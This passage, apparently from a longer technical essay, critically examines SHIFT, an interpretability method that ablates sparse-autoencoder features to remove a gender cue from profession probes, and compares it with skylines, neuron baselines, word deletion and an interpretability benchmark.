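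| Gemma | Feature skyline | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemma | Oracle | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

On Pythia, ablation alone achieves most of the improvement. The gap in profession accuracy between the groups the probe was trained on and the other groups was 74.8 percentage points for the original probe, 8.0 after ablation and 4.0 after retraining. This gap is twice the difference between gender accuracy and 50%. The retrained probe matches the oracle's average accuracy but is 2.9 points behind it in the worst group, so a slight dependence on gender seems to remain.

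Ablation alone helps much less with Gemma. Gender accuracy falls almost to 50%, but that isn't enough to show success, because a classifier that always answers "professor" would also have a gender accuracy of 50%. Worst-group accuracy is 50.0%, and profession accuracy rises by only 8.3 points. Marks and colleagues say that the ablations damaged performance on Gemma and that retraining restored it, but they do not explain the damage.

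Combining the published accuracies as before, Gemma's ablated probe averages 77.5% on the familiar groups and 74.5% on the unfamiliar ones. The group at 50.0% must be one of the unfamiliar two, because otherwise the other familiar group's accuracy would be 105%. The other unfamiliar group is therefore at 99.0%. One of these unfamiliar groups is nurses and the other is professors, so the probe now seems to give one of the two answers far too often.

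Zero-ablation can cause this kind of error. In an invented example, suppose a positive logit means "nurse". Features for female words add 6 to the logit for women and nothing for men, and the probe's constant term is −3, so gender alone gives +3 for women and −3 for men. Profession words add 1 for nurses and subtract 1 for professors.

| Biography | Original logit | After ablation | After ablation, constant reset to 0 |
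|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Male professor | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| Male nurse | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Female professor | 2 | −4 | −1 |

The original probe misclassifies the male nurse and the female professor. Ablating the female-words features removes all influence of gender, but the constant of −3 that balanced those features remains, so the probe classifies everyone as a professor. Every nurse now has a higher logit than every professor, so only the cut-off is wrong. The ambiguous set is enough to correct it because it contains both professions.

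This would explain why Gemma depends on retraining, but the figures don't prove it. Removing features in early layers could also disrupt what later layers compute from them, including information about profession, and refitting all the weights can repair some of that damage too. Whichever explanation is right, the ablated activations must still have contained the information about profession, because the retrained Gemma probe reaches the oracle's average accuracy of 95.0%.

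### Why the cue does not come back

Retraining the probe on the ambiguous set need not undo the ablation, even though gender still predicts every label perfectly, because the probe now receives different inputs. If two biographies that differ only in gender produce nearly the same averaged activations, no choice of weights can separate them, and the probe can only learn profession.

This can work even if some gender information remains. Marks and colleagues trained for one epoch with a small learning rate, which limits how large the weights can grow, so a weak gender signal changes the logit much less than a strong profession signal. Much longer training might amplify the gender signal, because even a weak signal can predict the label perfectly if it always matches it. They did not report how the result varies with training length.

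In the discussion under *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, one reply notes that the ablations might have left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the same rule, and that the experiment ruled this out. That result covers only the SAEs tested, and Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, produced a failure by using a worse dictionary.

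They kept only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each Pythia SAE. With these smaller SAEs, ablation gave 80.5% profession accuracy, 68.2% gender accuracy and 48.6% accuracy in the worst group. After retraining, the figures were 80.0%, 68.8% and 57.1%. Accuracy in the worst group improved somewhat, but the probe relied on gender as much as before. Many gender features were presumably among the seven-eighths discarded. The information they describe would then have stayed in the error terms, which SHIFT does not change, so the retrained probe could use it.

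This happened even though Muhamed and colleagues used information that SHIFT does not allow. Instead of asking a person to judge the features, they ranked them by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that worked best on held-out data. Neither method can select a feature that is missing from the dictionary.

They largely repaired the small SAEs without using labels. They used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from a general corpus, then trained the SAEs further on that text. Ablation and retraining then gave 93.2%, 52.1% and 88.5%, nearly the same as with the full SAEs. Cutting a dictionary to an eighth of its size by position is artificial, but an ordinary SAE could also lack a feature for a cue that is rare in general text.

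Retraining therefore corrects the probe's weights after a successful removal but cannot make up for an incomplete one. A user without a balanced set would have trouble telling whether the removal was complete, because the retrained probe should look accurate on more examples of male professors and female nurses in either case.

### What the controls rule out

As a control, Marks and colleagues ablated the same number of SAE features, chosen at random. This had no effect, as the table shows. The result rules out that removing any 55 features from Pythia would help, but that was never very likely. Few of Pythia's half a million features are active at once, so a random set of 55, if chosen uniformly, has on average 0.16 active features per token, and ablating it does nothing on most tokens.

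A more informative control would use 55 features chosen at random from the 67 in the circuit. All 67 have a large effect on the probe, so the comparison would isolate what the human judge contributed. Marks and colleagues did not report this control.

Marks and colleagues compare SHIFT with a feature skyline, which ablates the circuit features with the largest effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set (55 for Pythia, 43 for Gemma). The skyline has an advantage because SHIFT's user has no access to that set. Without retraining, the two methods have the same profession accuracy on Pythia, and Marks and colleagues conclude that their human judgements were optimal or near-optimal.

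The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears. Any two sets of 55 features chosen from 67 share at least 43, and any two sets of 43 chosen from 46 share at least 40. On Gemma, the human judge's set can therefore include at most three features that the skyline's doesn't. Even a careless judge who rejected the same number of features would have come close to the skyline. The Gemma results suggest that these few differences matter, since the skyline's profession accuracy is 4.8 points higher than SHIFT's.

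The skyline is also not an upper bound. On Pythia, SHIFT reaches a worst-group accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 62.9% for the skyline. SHIFT also brings gender accuracy closer to 50% on both models, even though the skyline uses gender accuracy to choose its features. The skyline ranks features by their separate effects and then removes them together, but the combined effect is not the sum of the separate ones. It also has to remove a fixed number of features, even if removing fewer would be better.

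The skyline's worst-group accuracy of 62.9% on Pythia is inconsistent with its other two figures. With four equal groups, a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3% imply an average of 84.2% on the two unfamiliar groups. If one of them were at 62.9%, the other would be at 105.5%. If the worst group were a familiar one, the other familiar group would have to be even higher. The worst-group accuracy must therefore be at least about 68.4%. Gemma's retrained probe has a smaller mismatch, with a worst group at 92.9% when the unfamiliar groups average 92.6%. Marks and colleagues may have computed worst-group accuracy on a different sample, or the table may contain an error. SHIFT's 76.0% may still be better than the skyline's true figure on Pythia, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

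### Would deleting the whole list do as well?

On Gemma, human judgement kept three of the 46 features from ablation. To test whether those three made any difference, someone could ablate the entire circuit, retrain on the ambiguous set and compare the results. No one seems to have published this test, although it would take little compute and no human judgement.

Deleting the last three features in the circuit and retraining might also work on Gemma. The retrained probe draws on 2,304 coordinates, and the ablated model still has all the features that were too weak to enter the circuit. Three features seem unlikely to supply everything needed for 95.0% accuracy. If most of the profession information comes from features outside the circuit, deleting the last three and retraining would lower accuracy only slightly. Removing whatever the biased probe relies on most and then fitting a new probe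 would then explain the Gemma result without any role for human judgement.

Experiments on Pythia show how redundant a circuit can be. Marks and colleagues ablated 55 features, 10 of which belong to the SAE on the embeddings, where each token still has its own fixed vector. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports the effects of ablating only these 10, or only the other 45, without retraining.

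| Features ablated | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 10 in the embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 elsewhere | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76% |

Removing the 10 embedding features raises profession accuracy by 23.7 points, and removing the other 45 raises it by about 22. Removing all 55 raises it by only 26.6, so the effects of the two groups mostly overlap. Later layers compute their gender features from the word embeddings, so if a word like "she" loses its gender component there, the later features receive less gender information.

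In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) ablated gender features in a single SAE, at the layer the Pythia probe uses. They used a TopK SAE, which allows a fixed number of features to be active on each token. Profession accuracy was 90%, compared with 88% when they used the older SAEs at all 16 sites. Much of the work of judging 67 features may therefore have been unnecessary.

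None of these experiments is the missing control, because they all removed gender features and kept the profession features. They show that a judge can miss many gender features without much harm, but not what happens when the judge also removes the features for nursing and academia.

Deleting the whole list should fail when the probe relies mainly on the intended signal. This can happen even with the same two professions and the same language model. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Gemma probes on male professors and female nurses, the probes mostly used profession, with 86% accuracy on profession and 64% on gender. A list of the most influential features would then consist largely of profession features, and deleting them all would remove the signal that the user wants. Marks and colleagues had chosen the Gemma layer where the probe generalised worst, which made a list dominated by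 gender features much more likely. Their list was hardly mixed, so human judgement had less to add than it would with a more mixed list.

### A language model as the judge

Reading features takes time, and anyone who wants to repeat SHIFT on hundreds of SAEs needs a faster judge. Karvonen and colleagues gave the job to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, the prompt contains the five passages that activate it most strongly, out of 10,000 random web texts, and its top five promoted tokens. It also includes four worked examples and a list of concepts, such as "gender", "nurse" and "professor". The judge summarises the passages and the promoted tokens in a sentence each, discusses its decision briefly, and gives the feature a score for every concept:

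| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 4 | Most of the passages and promoted tokens clearly relate to the concept |
| 3 | About half relate to it directly |
| 2 | Only some relate to it directly, and some more relate to it distantly |
| 1 | None relates to it directly, but single tokens have a distant connection |
| 0 | None has even a distant connection |

In one worked example, the feature is active on words about radio and television, such as "NBC" and "station". It receives a 4 for "filmmaker" and 0 for every other concept on the list, which includes several other professions. The score depends on which concepts are listed, and broadcasting is closer to film than to dentistry or accounting. A human reader might still hesitate over the 4, since running a radio station is not making films.

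To check the judge, Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples themselves, looked at the cases where the ratings differed, and adjusted the prompt. Afterwards, the agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, measured by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the proportion of cases in which the two raters agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the proportion in which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each rating. A kappa of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If both raters answered "related" half of the time, they would agree on 50% of the features by chance. A kappa of 0.44 would then mean they agreed on 72% of the features, and 0.58 would mean 79%.

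Karvonen and colleagues regard agreement above 0.4 as reasonable, but these figures are modest for a distinction as plain as the one between gender and profession. Agreement on new features could also be lower, because sixty examples is a small sample and the final measurement may have used the same examples that guided the changes to the prompt.

The judge typically erred by giving a score of 0 to a feature that did relate to the concept. The automated version of SHIFT ablates influential features that the judge rates as unrelated to the intended task, so a nursing feature with a mistaken 0 for profession is removed along with the gender features. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this risk by counting any score of 1 or more as related.

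Another instruction in the prompt works against this caution. If the judge cannot find a coherent description of a feature, it should treat the feature as unrelated to every concept. Taken literally, this means ablating features that the judge cannot interpret. Marks and colleagues instead kept the Gemma features that they could not interpret. Which policy is better depends on what such features do, which is unknown because they have not been interpreted.

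The judge's verdicts may have little effect on the final result. When Karvonen and colleagues used the procedure to score SAEs, the scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81. They also put gender on the judge's list of concepts, so their experiments don't show whether a language model would notice a cue that nobody had named. Marks and colleagues proposed SHIFT for that situation.

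### Other annotators and other SAEs

A kappa of 0.58 would be easier to interpret alongside the kappa between two people. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary with the annotator and the task, but they did not measure how often two people would reject the same features.

Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable the features were, from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on the biography probe averaged 81.5, and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, so the features that a SHIFT user has to read are clearer than most. The raters were machine learning researchers from the online community of a training programme, and Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would vary more. The ratings also measure only whether a feature seemed understandable to the raters, who may have understood it differently from one another.

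Annotators commonly labeled a feature by the subject of its passages, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. In SHIFT, someone making this mistake might describe the female-words feature as "biographies" and keep it, instead of noticing which words activate it and removing it. The results for the 10 embedding features suggest that a few such mistakes should do little harm when the cue is as redundant as gender. Keeping those 10 would hurt most, since worst-group accuracy is only 58.5% when they are not removed.

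Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, produced the list differently. They replaced gradients with a sparse regression, which predicts the label from the features' activity and gives most features a weight of zero. They report comparable accuracy on a generalisation task with much less computation. Guo and colleagues found that regression on activity is generally a risky way to predict the effects of ablation, but a person who then keeps only the gender features may correct many of its mistakes.

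The SAE itself is a larger source of variation. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether this matters for ablation. The experiments used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs in each of three settings. Li paired the features of two SAEs so that the directions within each pair agreed as closely as possible, then ablated each feature in a pair on its own and compared the changes in the model's output. The second feature counted as a substitute for the first if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the first.

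By this test, the partner could substitute for the original feature in 12% of the pairs at a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% at a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% at a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed. When Li fitted a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE to imitate the original feature, the shares rose only to 13%, 43% and 72%. This suggests that few of the failures occurred because one SAE splits into several features what the other represents with one.

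SHIFT may depend less on the SAE's random seed than these figures suggest. It removes a whole group of gender features, and two SAEs could divide gender into different features while removing either group has much the same effect. Li tested features individually and did not test language models. Marks and colleagues report results for only one set of SAEs per model, so it is unclear how much the 89.0% or the 92.9% would change with another seed. Either way, a list of rejected features applies only to the SAEs it was made for, so anyone who retrains them has to judge the features again.

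## Doing the same with neurons

SAEs take a lot of compute to train, so they are worth training only if they can do something that the model's own coordinates cannot. Marks and colleagues tried to check this by repeating SHIFT with neurons in place of features. They scored individual coordinates of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and looked at the ones with the largest effects on the biography probe. They could interpret almost none of these neurons, which made it hard to tell which ones to ablate, so they abandoned the experiment.

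### Neurons that nobody could read

Their appendix shows two of these neurons. One is the neuron described earlier that responds to the edges of sentences and to capital letters and numbers. The other has positive values on tokens that start with a capital letter and negative values on many other tokens, among which they found no common theme. A capital letter can begin a woman's name or the name of a university, so ablating this neuron might remove gender, profession or both. The negative values make the neuron even harder to interpret, because a judge has to explain both its high and low values. An SAE feature is either zero or positive, so the judge has only one set of passages to explain.

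The crowdworkers who rated Pythia's features for interpretability also rated its neurons. For each feature or neuron, they saw the tokens that activated it most, the words whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated, and example passages shaded by activation. They then described it and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100.

| Units rated | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
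| The 30 with the largest effects on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest effects on the biography probe | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The gap is 20 points for random units and 45 points for the units that a SHIFT user would have to inspect. Neurons that matter to a task are about as hard to interpret as any others. The biography features may score so well partly because many of them respond to a pronoun or a name, which is easy to recognise.

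### Letting the balanced set choose

Marks and colleagues had no human judgements to use, so they built a neuron skyline. They used the balanced set to find the neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy, and mean-ablated 55 of them in Pythia and 43 in Gemma, the same numbers as in SHIFT. They did not retrain the probe. The last column of the table is the average accuracy on male nurses and female professors, calculated from profession and gender accuracy as before.

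| Model | Run | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Original probe | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| Pythia | Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma | Original probe | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% | 35.8% |
| Gemma | Neuron skyline | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% | 30.8% |

On Pythia, ablating the neurons raises accuracy on the unseen groups by 28 points, a little under half of the 60-point rise from the feature skyline, which chooses its units with the same information. On Gemma, ablating the neurons lowers accuracy on these groups overall. If the same group is worst in both runs, its accuracy falls from 18.2% to 5.6%, while accuracy in the other unseen group rises from about 53% to 56%. The ablation therefore seems to have moved the probe's cut-off towards one answer, as well as failing to remove gender.

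According to Marks and colleagues, ablating neurons fails because the neurons most involved in classifying gender are also useful for classifying profession. A made-up example shows how ablating them could make a probe worse. Let *g* be +1 for women and −1 for men, and let *p* be +1 for nurses and −1 for professors. Neuron A has the value 3*g* + 2*p*, neuron B has the value 2*g* + *p*, and the probe adds them to get a logit of 5*g* + 3*p*, where a positive logit means "nurse". Both neurons average zero over the balanced set, so mean-ablating either one sets it to zero.

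| Biography | Original | A ablated | B ablated | Gender direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Male professor | −8 | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Male nurse | −2 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Female professor | 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Neuron A has the larger gender effect, so a skyline would select it, but it also carries most of the profession signal. Ablating A raises the ratio of gender to profession in the logit from 5:3 to 2:1 and corrects no answers. Ablating B doesn't correct any either, and ablating both leaves nothing to classify with. The last column shows the result of subtracting the direction (3, 2), scaled by *g*, from the pair of activations. This leaves only profession, and every answer is right. A good SAE would have this direction in its dictionary even though no single neuron matches it.

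The accuracies fit this explanation but do not establish it. They would look similar if gender were spread over hundreds of neurons and 55 were too few to remove it. Marks and colleagues could have distinguished between the two explanations by reporting how much each chosen neuron contributes to profession, or by ablating more neurons.

### Was the comparison fair?

For the two skylines, Marks and colleagues set neurons to their mean but features to zero, which if anything favours the neurons. A neuron's usual value can be far from zero, so zeroing it would shift the logit for every biography. Zero-ablating features may have caused this kind of shift in Gemma. In the previous section's invented example, setting the female-words features to their mean would have kept the cut-off in the right place and let the probe classify everyone correctly without retraining. Using the same ablation for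 both would therefore probably widen the gap.

Retraining is a more serious difference, because the best SHIFT results come from retrained probes. Without retraining, features still do much better than neurons, with accuracy on Gemma's unseen groups at 77.1% for the feature skyline and 30.8% for the neuron skyline. It is less clear how retraining would affect the neuron results. Retraining raised SHIFT's profession accuracy on Gemma by 19 points, but the probe's gender accuracy was already close to 50% before retraining. After the neuron ablation, gender accuracy is still 84.3%, so gender remains easy to read from the activations, and nothing in the ambiguous set favors profession over gender when a new probe is trained. The closest comparison is with the truncated SAEs of Muhamed and colleagues, where retraining did not reduce the probe's reliance on gender.

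The number of units is the difference most likely to affect the result. In the layers up to the probe, Pythia has 8,192 neurons but more than half a million features. A dictionary that large can have separate features for things such as "she" and women's names, so deleting 55 of them can remove much of the gender signal and little else. There is no reason to expect 55 neurons to carry as much of the gender signal.

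The grammar experiments support this suspicion. Marks and colleagues built neuron circuits and feature circuits for subject-verb agreement and compared their **faithfulness**, the share of the model's performance that remains after mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. In Pythia, about 100 nodes in the feature circuits (the 2024 preprint says fewer than 100) account for most of the model's performance, while it takes around 1,500 neurons to account for half. For Gemma, the figures are about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons.

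These ratios overstate the features' advantage because the feature circuits also contain SAE errors. An error node in Pythia is a vector of 512 numbers but counts as one node, so ten of them can carry as much information as 5,120 neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. The feature circuits also depend heavily on the SAE errors in the residual stream.

The reverse test ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running, including the SAE errors. This avoids the problem and is closer to what SHIFT does. Ablating a few features was enough to destroy performance on verb agreement, but the same effect takes hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. The skyline ablates only 55 neurons, which looks like a small number for removing something as widespread as gender, even if part of the difference may come from how the nodes are counted. The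 grammar experiments treat one neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes, whereas the skyline ablates a neuron on every token.

Ablating more neurons would also remove more information about profession, and ablating all 512 at the probe's own site would leave it nothing to use. The best number presumably lies in between. Muhamed and colleagues' search for the best number of features would also work for neurons. The paper's code repository, *feature circuits*, has one notebook for SHIFT and all its baselines and skylines, so the search should be easy to run. However, both versions of the paper give results for only one number of neurons per model, without retraining. A neuron skyline with the best number of neurons and a retrained probe would settle the matter.

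### A better kind of neuron

The choice of neurons matters too. An MLP expands its input into a longer list of hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and then mixes them to produce its output. Marks and colleagues used coordinates of the output as their neurons. Nothing in the architecture makes a single output coordinate likely to be meaningful. The hidden activations are better candidates, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

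Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reran the verb-agreement test on Llama-3.1-8B with both kinds of neuron. Circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs for similar performance. With integrated gradients, the hidden-activation circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to an attribution method called RelP closed this gap. RelP holds the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each nonlinear function at their values for the current input. This makes the rest of the computation linear, and the method needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results in both the faithfulness test and the reverse test. Hidden activations also kept a large advantage over the other kinds of neuron when the attribution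 used single sentences instead of matched pairs, as it does in SHIFT.

Much of the advantage that features had in the original grammar experiments therefore came from a weak baseline. Hidden activations may still do worse than features on the biographies, because the residual stream carries word embeddings directly to the probe, and ablating MLP neurons cannot remove the gender component of "she" from that path. Ten embedding features accounted for much of SHIFT's effect on Pythia, so this could be a serious handicap.

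A person would also still have to interpret the neurons, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method found 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions written by a language model. Some of these were clear. For example, one neuron responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, and rescaling its activation made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions. This neuron is much more useful than the two in the SHIFT appendix. A language model could perhaps judge a few hundred such neurons for SHIFT, but Arora and colleagues did not test their method on a debiasing task.

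### Features, neurons and supervised directions on one benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons, SAE features and directions learned from labels on the same tasks. Three of the researchers, including Mueller, had also worked on SHIFT. The benchmark's causal variable localisation track starts from a hypothesis about an intermediate quantity that the model computes, and a method has to find the part of an activation vector that carries this quantity.

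One task, RAVEL, is about the country, continent and language of cities. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and a second text mentions Tokyo. The test runs the model on both, copies the supposed continent information from the Tokyo run into the Paris run, and checks whether the answer changes to "Asia". If the base prompt is about the language of Paris instead, the same swap should leave the answer as "French". The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

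Let *h<sub>b</sub>* be the activation vector on the base prompt and *h<sub>c</sub>* the vector on the second text. The methods differ in what they copy:

$$\text{Neurons:}\quad h' = h_b + \sum_{i \in S} (h_{c,i} - h_{b,i})\,e_i$$

$$\text{SAE features:}\quad h' = h_b + \sum_{i \in S} \big(f_i(h_c) - f_i(h_b)\big)\,v_i$$

$$\text{Learned directions:}\quad h' = h_b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(u_j \cdot (h_c - h_b)\big)\,u_j$$

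Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of coordinate *i*, and *S* is the set of chosen units. To choose *S*, Mueller and colleagues used pairs of inputs with known correct answers to train a mask so that the swaps gave those answers as often as possible. They did the same for principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The learned directions *u<sub>j</sub>* come from **distributed alignment search (DAS)**, which uses the same kind of supervision to find the directions themselves. The learned directions are perpendicular to each other and have length one. For RAVEL, the number of learned directions *k* is an eighth of the number of coordinates, or 288 in Gemma.

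The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B averaged over layers, with the best layer's result in brackets. The last column is from a multiple-choice task in which the model must track the right answer's position in the list.

| Units swapped | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 77 (93) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 63 (84) |
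| Principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 52 (81) |
| SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 51 (65) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 44 (77) |

In RAVEL, half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a method that did nothing would score about 50%. Averaged over layers, the SAE's 49% for country is no better than leaving the model alone.

The benchmark tests both neurons and SAE features on 16 combinations of model, task and variable. Neurons have the higher average in all 16. When each method uses its best layer, SAE features lead in three, by one point each time. DAS has a higher average than neurons in 15 of the 16. The exception is a task about carrying digits in addition, on which every method was close to chance with Gemma. The success of DAS suggests that the best units are usually directions that combine several neurons, which supports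 part of Marks and colleagues' explanation for their neuron skyline. But the SAEs, which were trained without labels, did not find directions that beat the neurons on average.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that the benchmark's organisers held later. The entries that improved substantially on causal variable localisation used nonlinear functions or small neural networks during training. Linear directions, including those DAS finds, may therefore be too simple to capture some variables.

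### Why features win in one test and lose in the other

The benchmark doesn't limit how many neurons a method can use. Mueller and colleagues trained the mask without a size penalty, so it can select hundreds of neurons, and it selects them jointly. Unwanted information in one neuron can then partly offset unwanted information in another. The neuron skyline was limited to 55 or 43 neurons, ranked by their separate effects. Such a limit is less of a problem for features because each one is more specific.

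Swapping a value is also harder than removing one. If the SAE's error contains part of the information that Paris is in Europe, that part remains even when every feature is swapped, whereas swapping every neuron replaces the whole vector. SHIFT also leaves the SAE's error unchanged, but its probe can give the right answer as long as the remaining gender signal is weaker than the profession signal.

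Gender in biographies may also suit SAEs unusually well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* attributes much of the method's success to features for individual words, whereas the model has to compute the position of an answer. Averaged over layers, SAE features score 1 to 4 points below neurons on facts about cities and 6 to 14 points below them on multiple-choice questions. However, the multiple-choice gap is about as large when the variable is the answer letter, which is a single token, so the difference between words and more abstract quantities cannot be the whole explanation.

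Finally, the benchmark does not measure how readable the units are. Its masks and DAS directions are trained on pairs that specify which answer should change and which should stay the same, so nobody has to understand the units. SHIFT is meant for cases where no such pairs exist. In the ambiguous set, any two biographies that differ in profession also differ in gender, so a mask or direction trained on them could not learn to change one without the other.

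## Comparing SHIFT with simpler ways of removing the cue

Someone who already knows that a classifier relies on gender can try deleting the gendered words from the text, which is much simpler than using an SAE. Hua tried this on the nurse and professor biographies in a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. This post is the online critique that earlier sections cited on the effect of ablating only the embedding features. Hua mainly argues that the biography task is too simple to validate SHIFT, because SAE features that recognised only individual words would have been enough to succeed at it.

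### Deleting the gendered words

Hua removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the ambiguous set. Using activations from layer 1 of Pythia, the probe reached 93.7% profession accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2% in the worst group. SHIFT with retraining reached 93.1% and 89.0%, so the two methods performed almost equally well. Deleting these words doesn't require an SAE, attribution scores or a person to interpret features.

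However, SHIFT's probe uses layer 4, where deletion gave only 86.5% accuracy. The original probe had 61.9% and the oracle 93.0%, so deletion closes 79% of the gap, while SHIFT with retraining closes all of it. Even without retraining, SHIFT does slightly better than deletion, at 88.5%. The post doesn't report worst-group accuracy for deletion at layer 4, and accuracy on male nurses or female professors could be much lower than the 86.5% average.

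Layer 1 is a fair choice only if a user could arrive at it without a balanced set. Marks and colleagues chose layer 4 for Pythia because the original probe was most accurate there on held-out biographies from the ambiguous set. A user of word deletion could repeat that search on the scrubbed text and might well find a different layer best, since layer 4 was chosen using biographies in which gender predicted every label. The post doesn't describe such a search. If Hua picked layer 1 for its accuracy on the balanced set, the 93.7% benefits from information that a SHIFT user doesn't have. Nobody has reported SHIFT's accuracy with a probe at layer 1 either, so the two methods can be compared at the same layer only at layer 4, where SHIFT did better.

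Deletion may do worse at layer 4 because the list of deleted words leaves out first names and words like "husband". By layer 4, attention could have copied gender information from a first name to many other tokens in the biography, and averaging over tokens would combine these traces. At layer 1, the model has had fewer layers in which to spread them. Alternatively, removing pronouns may make the text so ungrammatical that the later layers process it badly. Running the oracle on scrubbed text at both layers would help separate these explanations, because bad processing would hurt the oracle too.

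Deletion works even though it leaves some clues to gender in the text. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names as well as pronouns, classifiers could still predict a person's gender about two times in three, and the shorter list must leave more clues. Deletion works anyway because a probe learns whatever predicts the label best. In the original ambiguous set, "she" or "he" predicts the label in nearly every case. After deletion, a probe that relied on the remaining gender clues would make many mistakes on its training data, while one that relied on words like "patients" and "research" would make few, so training favours profession. The same deletion would probably help less with two professions whose biographies use similar words.

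### A task that word counts can solve

Hua also trained probes on the average of a biography's embeddings, before the language model has done any processing. If *e*(*t*) is the fixed embedding of token *t*, and *w* and *c* are the probe's weights and constant, the logit for a biography of *T* tokens is

$$z = c + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} w \cdot e(t_j) = c + \sum_{t} \frac{n_t}{T}\, s_t, \qquad s_t = w \cdot e(t)$$

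where *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of times token *t* occurs. Each token has one score, *s<sub>t</sub>*, and the logit depends only on how often each token appears. The order of the words makes no difference.

Such a probe, using embeddings from a model other than Pythia, reached 89% when trained on balanced data with true profession labels and 92.7% when trained on the ambiguous set with the gendered words deleted. A biased training set shouldn't beat a balanced one, and the post attributes the reversal to the random seed. Pythia's own embeddings worked less well. Still, a classifier that only counts words came within half a point of the oracle's 93.0% with Pythia's layer 4. The intended signal in this task is therefore about as easy to find in individual words as the cue is.

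The formula also shows that SHIFT is close to word deletion when it ablates embedding features. Ablating feature *i* changes the embedding of token *t* from *e*(*t*) to *e*(*t*) − *f<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)*v<sub>i</sub>*. An average of only three features are active per token in Pythia's embedding SAE, so each ablation changes the vectors of only the few words that activate the feature. "She" might lose the part of its vector that marks it as female but keep the part that marks it as a pronoun, whereas deleting the word removes both. Either way, the rest of the model no longer receives the gender cue from "she".

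This would explain why ablating the 10 embedding features helped Pythia's probe more than ablating the 45 features elsewhere. Embedding features can only represent words, since an embedding contains nothing else, while the other 45 could in principle have represented something more abstract.

### What SHIFT's first author conceded

Marks, the SHIFT paper's first author, agreed in the comments with the main point, that someone with the same resources as a SHIFT user can match SHIFT on this task. He still thought the experiment showed that the method works as intended, since retraining had not brought back the reliance on gender. But he accepted that word deletion had refuted the claim that SHIFT outperforms simpler alternatives.

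Marks also considered a defence of SHIFT and found it shaky. The defence is that word deletion worked here but will fail on cues that aren't tied to particular words, while nobody has given a reason why SHIFT should fail on those. Marks pointed out that SHIFT may have succeeded on the biographies only because ablating the gender features amounts to deleting the gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deletion does. He saw "very weak evidence" against this in the results without embedding features, and thought that only tests on other tasks could settle the matter. He suggested the Amazon reviews task, in which the two signals are a product's category and the reviewer's opinion of it.

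This seems the right way to weigh the result. Word deletion can't remove some cues, such as an arrogant tone, but the biography experiment doesn't show whether SAEs have features for them.

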